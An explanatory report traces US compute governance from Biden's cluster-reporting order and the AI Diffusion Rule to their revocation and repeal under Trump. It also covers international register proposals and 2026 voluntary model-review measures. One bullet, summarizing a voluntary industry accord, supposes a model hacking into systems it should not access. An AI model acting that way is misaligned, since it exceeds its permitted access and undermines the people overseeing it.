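# How US policy on compute reporting and international AI oversight changed from Biden to Trump

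## Background: what it means to report, license or register computing power

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the chips that supply it. Under President Joe Biden, it became central to US policy on advanced AI. An executive order of October 2023 required the owners of very large AI computing clusters (many chips joined by a fast network to work on one task) to report them to the federal government. A rule of January 2025 set up worldwide licensing for exports of advanced AI chips. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office that month. His administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026. At the United Nations, it rejected centralized international governance of AI.

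The measures often grouped under "compute governance" put duties on different people, gave different powers to whoever received the information, and rested on legal instruments that vary widely in how long they last.

### Why governments chose compute

Developers need three technical inputs to make an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and a finished model is a file, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) used this contrast to make what became the standard argument for governing compute. A government can detect compute because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power. It can also count compute and deny someone access to it. Very few companies make AI chips, and several critical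 steps in their production have fewer than three suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) found the chip supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials, where each internationally controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Compute also served as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are harder to measure. Belfield notes that governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it. The developer knows the size of a training run in advance, and bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models. A compute threshold therefore let a regulator target only a handful of projects a year.

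As of 2026, the link between training compute and capability has clearly weakened. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that developers now get much of a model's ability after training, by letting it work longer on each answer, sampling many answers, or giving it tools and memory. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model uses more compute when it answers. None of the US, EU or UK thresholds that Ansari reviews covers the compute a model uses to answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can also gain capability by adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

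*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) goes further, arguing from diminishing returns to scale that restricting total compute may not keep frontier capability scarce. This prediction comes from a theoretical model, and the paper hedges it. Ansari's conclusion is more moderate and probably more accurate. He finds that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but are not a sufficient basis for regulation on their own.

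These objections apply more strongly to a threshold on models than to a duty to report clusters. A developer who shifts computing power from training models to answering users' queries still needs chips, and needs a great many to serve the public. Sastry and colleagues expected compute figures to show who has the most capacity for running models as well as for training them. A list of large clusters is therefore still a decent guide to who could build or serve frontier AI. But it is little help in judging what any particular model can do, and it misses models small enough to run on consumer hardware.

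### Operations and operations per second

An operation is one arithmetic step by a chip, such as a multiplication. The total number of operations measures the size of a training run, while floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, measure how fast a chip or cluster works. Writers on AI policy often use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used both measures. It required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold. The order also required reports on any cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s if its machines were in a single data center and connected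 by a network running at more than 100 gigabits per second. These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined others.

A little arithmetic connects the two main thresholds. Chips in a real training run never reach their theoretical peak, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose that a cluster at the threshold manages 40% of its peak, which is a plausible figure for a well-run project:

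- 10^20 operations per second × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second
- 10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^19 operations per second) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

So the cluster threshold covered machines that could complete a training run at the model threshold in about a month, or in under 12 days if they ran at peak speed throughout. A cluster that fast needs roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order.

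Because the two thresholds did not match exactly, a developer could have trained a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report, though the developer would still have had to report the model. A cluster a tenth as fast as the reporting threshold reaches 10^26 operations in about 290 days. The mismatch is much larger for biological models. A cluster of 10^17 FLOP/s, or perhaps 100 chips, reaches their threshold of 10^23 operations in about 29 days, and reports on large clusters would not have revealed such a project.

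### Who tells whom

Under a reporting requirement, a company tells its own government what it has. Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The government could compile the reports and use them for planning, but the reporting requirement did not make owners seek permission to have a cluster. Early press coverage blurred this distinction. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics wrote that the order called for clusters "to be registered with the government", which sounds more like a condition for operating one.

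A reporting duty still has drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the idea, warn that a government office holding such reports would be an unusually attractive target for spies. Reporting could also lead to stricter rules. Belfield favors a path on which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval in advance. Someone who opposes requiring approval therefore has a reason to resist notification, even if notifying the government takes little effort.

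Under a licensing system, an exporter must tell the exporting government what it wants to send, to whom and where, and wait for permission. The government may grant the license, attach conditions or refuse. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licensing. BIS also writes license exceptions, which let some shipments go ahead without an individual application. According to BIS's abstract, the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule combined wider controls with new exceptions for destinations that raise no security concerns. Licensing lets a government steer who builds what abroad, which reports alone cannot do. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the rule's aim as ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

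Export licensing has two gaps. It does not cover a cluster that an American company builds in Texas for its own use. It has also traditionally applied to the movement of chips, but a customer in another country can rent time on a chip over the internet. BIS (2026) presented its November 2026 rule as a response to the second gap.

The remaining arrangement, declaration to an international register, has only been proposed. States or owners would declare large clusters to an international body, which could then check the declarations. Proposals differ on whether the body could do more than that.

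### The proposal for an international register

Sastry and colleagues sketch a chip register in which manufacturers would put a unique identifier on each advanced chip, and makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so that auditors could find out where a missing chip had gone and who was liable. Their main aim is to let governments know how much compute each actor holds. Belfield would add an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, to monitor whether each country's own regulation meets a common standard. Countries without its certification could not import advanced chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have the custodians of AI hardware report their computation to both a national agency and an international one. The international agency would then agree limits with legal force in the member states.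 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose members would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use, in order to stop progress toward AI far beyond human ability.

(The draft treaty uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense. The US government no longer does. Under the order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), "super intelligence", or SI, has since September 2026 been its official term for AI of any ability.)

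*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how an international body could check declarations about computing clusters. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared clusters did what their owners said, and that nobody was using large amounts of compute without declaring it, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. The paper describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached from outside to read network traffic or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. States could start using these three fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until much more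 research is done.

Advocates rely heavily on the nuclear precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists the IAEA's methods for checking declared sites and finding undeclared ones (inspections, cameras, environmental samples, satellite images, accounts of nuclear material) and credits them with exposing secret programs in Iran and North Korea. The record is mixed, however, since North Korea responded by leaving the treaty. The analogy is also weaker for hidden sites, because computation leaves nothing like the physical traces that uranium enrichment can leave for inspectors to sample. Satellites can spot a large data center, but Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware, and that a state could put one underground at extra cost. They also worry that corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse the information, so they propose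 exempting small-scale computing and covering only large operators.

### The legal instruments

How long a measure survives a change of president depends heavily on its legal form.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | Directs federal agencies; reaches companies only through powers that Congress has already granted | Another order, which a new president can sign on the first day |
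| Proposed rule | An agency such as BIS | None yet; the agency is asking for comments | The agency withdraws it or never finishes it |
| Interim final rule | An agency | Binds companies once in effect; the agency takes comments afterward | A further rule, or a resolution of Congress that becomes law |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Binds whomever it covers | Another statute |
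| UN General Assembly resolution | A vote of member states | Recommends; does not bind states | Little to undo: a government can ignore it |

Biden's reporting requirement combined an executive order with a statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to give information about the industrial base. When Trump revoked the order, he ended the instruction to collect reports but left the statute in place. A later president could order the same reports without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

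An interim final rule is harder to get rid of. The AI Diffusion Rule remained law for about 18 months without being enforced. The Commerce Department announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that, with a five-year limitation period, they might still have to answer for shipments made in reliance on the press release.

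Commerce ended this with another interim final rule. The rule took effect on the day of publication and is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Sequence of events

- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires reports on large models and clusters.
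- **September 2024:** BIS proposes a rule to put the reporting on a regular schedule.
- **January 13, 2025:** The Biden administration releases the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **May 13, 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes its AI policy, "America's AI Action Plan".
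- **September 2025:** The United States tells the UN Security Council that it rejects centralized control and global governance of AI.
- **March 13, 2026:** Word comes that BIS has withdrawn a final rule on "AI Action Plan Implementation" from White House review, as reported in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).
- **May 12, 2026:** GAO issues its decision on the non-enforcement press release.
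- **September 29, 2026:** Trump signs the order that replaces the government's term "artificial intelligence".
- **November 19, 2026:** A new BIS rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds license requirements, including some for data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely.

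## The duty to report large clusters, and what replaced it

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports on AI models and computing clusters. The heavier duty, on models, applied to any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to. The company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it protected the training process and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behavior. The order's definition covered broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

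The duty to report clusters was broader, covering any individual or organization with a large enough cluster, so a university or an investment fund would have had to report even if it never trained a language model. It also required less information. Owners had to report only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, not who used it or what for.

The interim threshold of 10^20 operations per second applied only to machines in a single data center, so an owner could avoid reporting by splitting the same chips between two linked data centers.

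Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have had to require their foreign resellers to pass on the same information and check customers' identities. In the interim, a training run counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster at the reporting threshold, so a customer could have avoided notice by using a smaller cluster for longer. The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with foreign threats. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order a year later. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on training runs but left in place an older order on checking foreign customers' identities,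 which Trump had signed on January 19, 2021.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, according to its later Federal Register notice (2024). Because BIS chose the recipients for their work on models, the survey could have missed anyone who owned a large cluster but only rented it out.

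The notice of September 11, 2024, proposed a permanent system. Anyone who planned a reportable training run or cluster within the next six months would have had to email BIS by a fixed date each quarter. For example, a company that expected in April to bring a new cluster into service in September would have notified BIS by April 15, covering its plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any partial answers and seven days to clarify anything unclear. For seven quarters afterward, it would have had to confirm that it had nothing new to report. The duty would have covered US companies' foreign branches as well as their domestic operations.

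BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster by dropping the single-site condition, which had excluded data centers linked across sites, and raising the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Nvidia's usual networking ran at 400 Gbit/s per chip for H100 clusters and 200 for the previous generation, so the higher threshold would probably have still covered new AI clusters but excluded older ones. BIS also specified that owners should calculate a cluster's speed "without sparsity", which greatly affects how many chips a cluster needs to reach the reporting threshold.

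The proposal listed topics that BIS's follow-up questions had to address, and the specific ones all concerned models: training activities, weights, and red-team results. The list omitted location and total computing power, the core of the order's duty on clusters, though the notice's introduction mentioned both. BIS could still have asked about them, since the list was open-ended. But the emphasis on models suggests that BIS saw clusters mainly as a way to find model developers.

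BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is trivial for a company that can afford a cluster of that size.

### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The number of chips needed to reach the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second depends on which measure of chip speed one uses. A chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, and the order did not specify how many bits to assume. Chipmakers also advertise a higher speed "with sparsity", which assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Training runs seldom benefit from this. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds for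 the H100 and the next-generation B200.

| Way of counting | H100: operations per second | H100s needed | B200: operations per second | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | 51,000 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | 51,000 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 9 × 10^15 | 11,000 |

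An owner of 30,000 H100s could therefore have argued either way about whether the order applied. The proposed rule would have removed the rows with sparsity but kept the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, which differ by a factor of two. BIS could have avoided this problem by using the measure in US export controls, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation and so gives an H100 nearly the same score at either precision.

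Far more clusters would qualify in 2026 than when BIS made its estimate. If a B200 draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a one-gigawatt data center could run 500,000 of them. That is about 11 times the threshold even on the strictest count, and several companies have been building sites on that scale. The number of companies that own qualifying clusters has probably grown much less, since the same few firms own most of the largest sites. Exact numbers are not public, so research groups such as Epoch AI estimate the size of clusters from satellite images, permits and company announcements. This method is reasonable but leaves more room for error than asking the owners.

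### Confidentiality, and sharing the reports abroad

BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. BIS said the section forbids publishing or disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national defense".

The clause would have been a serious obstacle to an international register. On a plain reading, it applies to disclosure to a foreign government or an international inspectorate as much as to a newspaper. To share the list, a president would have had to find that keeping it secret harmed national defense, which would be hard to argue about the locations of the country's most valuable computers. BIS could probably have published national totals that identified no company, as it does in other industrial studies, but inspectors need to know which building to visit. A US government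 that wanted to join a register would do better to get a new statute from Congress or have owners declare their clusters directly to the international body.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of the order objected to its use of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure military supplies. BIS replied that the act explicitly allows it to collect information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". Defense contractors were already putting AI into aircraft, signals intelligence and cyber defense, and the government needed to know how many American companies could supply advanced models and how reliable and secure those models were.

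This reply works well for clusters, which are literally industrial capacity. It is less convincing for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. BIS justified collecting those results by saying that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who might misuse the models. A quarterly duty with no end date also goes well beyond a one-time survey. The order was revoked before any court ruled on these points.

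Others objected that compute is a poor proxy for risk, for the reasons given in the background above. BIS conceded that the 10^26 threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so at first the rule would have applied mostly to planned models. The best reply is that the threshold only determined who had to answer questions. If it covered a harmless project, answering them would have taken some staff time, and the order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. The objection would be much stronger if the government had later used the same threshold to decide who could train a model.

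Another objection was the risk of espionage, which Sastry and colleagues had warned about. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, but proposed to take the quarterly notices by email. Section 705 restrains officials but doesn't stop foreign spies. This seems the most serious of the objections, though it applies mainly to the reports on models. A description of how a company guards its model weights would be far more useful to a thief than a report on a cluster, because a building that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide anyway.

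### Revocation

Trump ended the reporting duty on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, when Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order and dozens of others. Three days later, Executive Order 14179, as reproduced by the legal reference site CustomsMobile, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also required White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and required the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

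BIS had not finalized its proposed rule by then, and it is unclear whether the agency ever formally withdrew it. This hardly matters in practice, since the proposal had never taken effect and cited the revoked order as part of its authority. The status of the Defense Production Act matters more, because a new reporting order would need the act's power to demand information, which was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress extended it.

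### Voluntary review of models

The Trump administration's later measures concern models, not clusters. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and on June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory license or clearance for new models.

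Selecting models by what they can do addresses the complaint that compute is a poor proxy for capability, but the government learns of a model later because a model must exist before it can be tested. Under BIS's proposal, developers would have notified the government of a large training run up to six months before it began. Developers also cannot check a model against a classified threshold without asking the government, whereas they can calculate training compute themselves.

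The administration did not publish the resulting framework when it was due, but details had leaked by August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described a 30-day review during which models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and limits even on the developer's own employees. Companies that release their models' weights openly did not know whether they could take part, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. On September 9, a group of advocates was still urging Trump to release the framework, in a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) posted by the advocacy organization ARI.

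On September 29 Trump signed two more documents. One was the order renaming AI "super intelligence", which placed no duties on cluster owners. The other was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

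- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it should not
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Those reports stay with the company, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Nvidia, which also signed, has better information than almost anyone about who has bought large numbers of AI chips, but the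 accord contains no commitment to share it.

So neither the June order, nor the September order, nor the accord requires anyone to report a cluster.

### Bills in Congress, and laws elsewhere

Congress has considered going further on models. The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House in July, keeps Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations but counts fine-tuning and other later training toward it. Developers that also pass certain levels of revenue and AI spending would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. The bill defines 22 terms but does not define a computing cluster or a data center. Another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*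 (2026), would have developers report AI incidents to Commerce. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission.

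An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have made cluster reporting a legal requirement. It was introduced a month before Trump returned to office and would have required data centers at Biden's threshold of 10^20 operations per second to report their facilities to a new office in the Commerce Department. That office could also have blocked the release of dangerous models. The policy database AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

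The closest proposal to Biden's reporting duty in the current Congress is an environmental bill. In November 2026, Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer proposed requiring AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, 50 megawatts would run about 25,000 B200s, which could perform 5.6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a little over half of Biden's threshold. If the bill passed, the government would probably have a list of most of the clusters that Executive Order 14110 was meant to find, but with data on their environmental effects instead of their computing power.

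## The AI Diffusion Rule, from worldwide licensing to repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 governed what companies and governments could build abroad with American chips, whereas the reporting duty covered clusters in the United States. Since 2023, BIS had required licenses for advanced AI chips going to China and a few dozen other countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operated. The new rule extended this requirement worldwide, with exceptions and quotas that determined who was exempt from needing a license and who could count on getting one.

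The rule also covered chips that never pass through the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but they use American software and equipment, and the United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign goods made with its technology. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applied this jurisdiction to advanced chips bound for "any location worldwide".

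### Three groups of countries

The first group was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company located and headquartered in this group could buy chips without a license if it signed a one-time certificate promising not to transfer the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced closed models.

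The rule was strictest for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS would review license applications for exports to these destinations with a presumption of denial.

All other countries fell into a middle group, for which BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country had used up its allocation, and then refuse them. This group included 17 of the 27 European Union members, including Poland and Portugal, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states. BIS also considered where a company's ultimate parent was based, so a Chinese-owned data center in Germany counted as Chinese.

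### What a country allocation would buy

BIS measured allocations in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Each country in the middle group got 790 million TPP:

- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s
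- 790,000,000 ÷ 16 bits = 49.4 million trillion operations per second, or about 4.9 × 10^19

The first result matches the White House fact sheet, which put the cap at 50,000 advanced chips per country. The second is about half the 10^20 threshold for a single cluster in Biden's executive order, or almost exactly equal to it if the owner counts 8-bit operations. The allocation had to last from 2025 through 2027, although chips that arrived before 2025 did not count against it. Because BIS fixed the allocation in TPP, it would have covered fewer chips as they got faster. For example, it would have covered about 22,000 B200s.

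A government could get up to twice as much by giving Washington assurances about matters such as export controls and technology security. BIS listed no such governments when it published the rule.

An exception for small orders let any buyer outside the embargoed group receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS counted only licensed chips against a country's allocation, so these orders did not reduce it. The exporter had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer. Subsidiaries of the same parent shared one limit, so a company could not raise its limit by creating more subsidiaries.

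### Approved data center operators

Large cloud companies needed far more than this, and BIS offered them two kinds of advance approval. An approved operator did not need a license for each shipment, and its chips did not count against the host country's allocation (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

A "universal" operator had to have its headquarters in the first group. It could build anywhere except in the embargoed countries and Macau, but could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the first group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. These percentages could be generous to large companies. One with the equivalent of two million H100s could have put the equivalent of 140,000 in Malaysia, nearly three times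 Malaysia's own allocation.

A "national" operator could be headquartered in a middle-group country, but needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its limit in each country rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) converts the final figure to 320,000 advanced chips. A single approved company could eventually have owned more than six times as much computing power as all the unapproved buyers in its country combined.

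In exchange, operators accepted a long list of duties:

- **Physical security:** no windows in the core server areas, and either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
- **Cybersecurity:** the standard that the US government sets for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with a yearly outside assessment.
- **Suppliers and staff:** no dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, and checks on employees' ties to Chinese state bodies.
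- **Reporting:** an account of the operator's chips, facility by facility, twice a year. National operators also had to list their customers, and to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first US export control on AI model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending their weights abroad required a license, except for companies from the first group that stored them securely. By default, BIS would refuse licenses for companies from anywhere else. The same control applied to models trained abroad on American chips.

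Developers who published their weights were exempt. The threshold would also rise as published models improved, since BIS did not control a closed model if its developer had used less compute than it would take to match the best open one. This was sensible, because there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download an equally good model. It also meant that the control would have covered fewer and fewer models if open models kept up with closed ones.

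The rule did not stop foreigners from using the models. Operators could still sell access over the internet and rent out chips for inference (running a finished model), unless the US government later restricted the same services in the United States.

### Who set the terms

The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set export and security terms for the world's AI market. The rule regulated compute worldwide, but the United States controlled it alone. BIS chose the 18 partners and set the allocations, and would review them each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. Other governments could negotiate for more chips, but they had no vote on the rule and no right to see the reports.

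Those reports would have been the closest thing yet to a global register of large clusters. They would also have covered much of the domestic information that Executive Order 14110 had sought. The limits on universal operators were shares of their total computing power, so a big US cloud company that wanted to build freely overseas would have had to tell BIS about its American data centers too. But only US agencies would have received the information, so a country like Poland would have learned nothing from it about clusters in the United States.

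### The case for the rule, and the objections

BIS gave its reasons for the rule in the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). US intelligence and homeland security officials expected advanced models to help militaries, hackers and repressive governments, and make it easier for non-experts to build chemical or biological weapons. BIS also expected large benefits in health care, education and other areas if trusted operators ran the models securely. Controls aimed only at China could not both prevent the harms and secure the benefits, because a buyer in a third country could resell chips to China or train a dangerous model itself. A quota limits the damage from either, even when the licensing office misjudges a buyer.

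Chip makers thought the rule was too damaging. When it came out, Nvidia argued that it would weaken American competitiveness by sending customers to foreign suppliers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The counterargument is that in early 2025 no foreign supplier had comparable chips to sell in large numbers, and Chinese manufacturers could not meet demand at home. That is convincing for the rule's first three years but weaker over a decade, because a country that expects to hit a quota has a good reason to help a rival supplier grow.

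Countries in the middle group objected to their ranking. Two European commissioners complained on the day of the release that the rule restricted some EU members and not others, which fits poorly with a single market. Defenders could point out that 50,000 chips was more than most of these countries planned to buy, and that small orders, government assurances and national operators all offered ways around the limit. But every route to a large cluster depended on approval that Washington could withdraw. A Polish company planning a ten-year investment had reason to worry about that even if it never came near the quota.

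The security argument also explains only part of the rule. Strict standards for data centers make chips harder to steal or misuse wherever they are. But the requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power in the United States looks more like industrial policy, since it applied even to data centers in the United Kingdom or Japan.

### Non-enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, replace it later and tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. According to the research firm Kharon, BIS said the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

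BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One covered training AI models on advanced chips, where BIS was mainly worried about Chinese developers. Another advised companies on how to avoid selling to smugglers. The third concerned China's own chips. BIS initially announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, then softened this to a warning that using them risked a violation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* uses the softer wording.

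The announcement left exporters unsure whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies, which the Diffusion Rule had folded into its worldwide requirement. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) without licenses. BIS did not publish a clarification until May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains the bureau's position that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. If so, the gap was in communication and enforcement rather than in the law, and BIS could have closed it with a sentence in the original press release.

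### Bilateral deals and a withdrawn draft

For the next 18 months, the administration handled large exports mostly case by case. Trump promoted chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) when he visited both in the week of the May announcement. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-group country over three years. The first big approvals were smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Even if a GB300 counts for no more than a B200, at 36,000 TPP, each company's limit is 1.26 billion TPP, or 1.6 times a standard country allocation.

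These approvals came with security and reporting conditions, so they resembled the Diffusion Rule's national operator status. But the administration negotiated the terms privately, and other countries could not look up what they would have to do to get the same approvals.

Trump also set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government would support the packages it selected, for example with financing. Commerce asked for public comments on the program in the Federal Register (2025) on October 28. The program does not license exports, so participants must still follow the export rules.

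In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls on China, where the Diffusion Rule had kept a presumption that license applications would be refused. Under a policy published in the Federal Register (2026), BIS would consider applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

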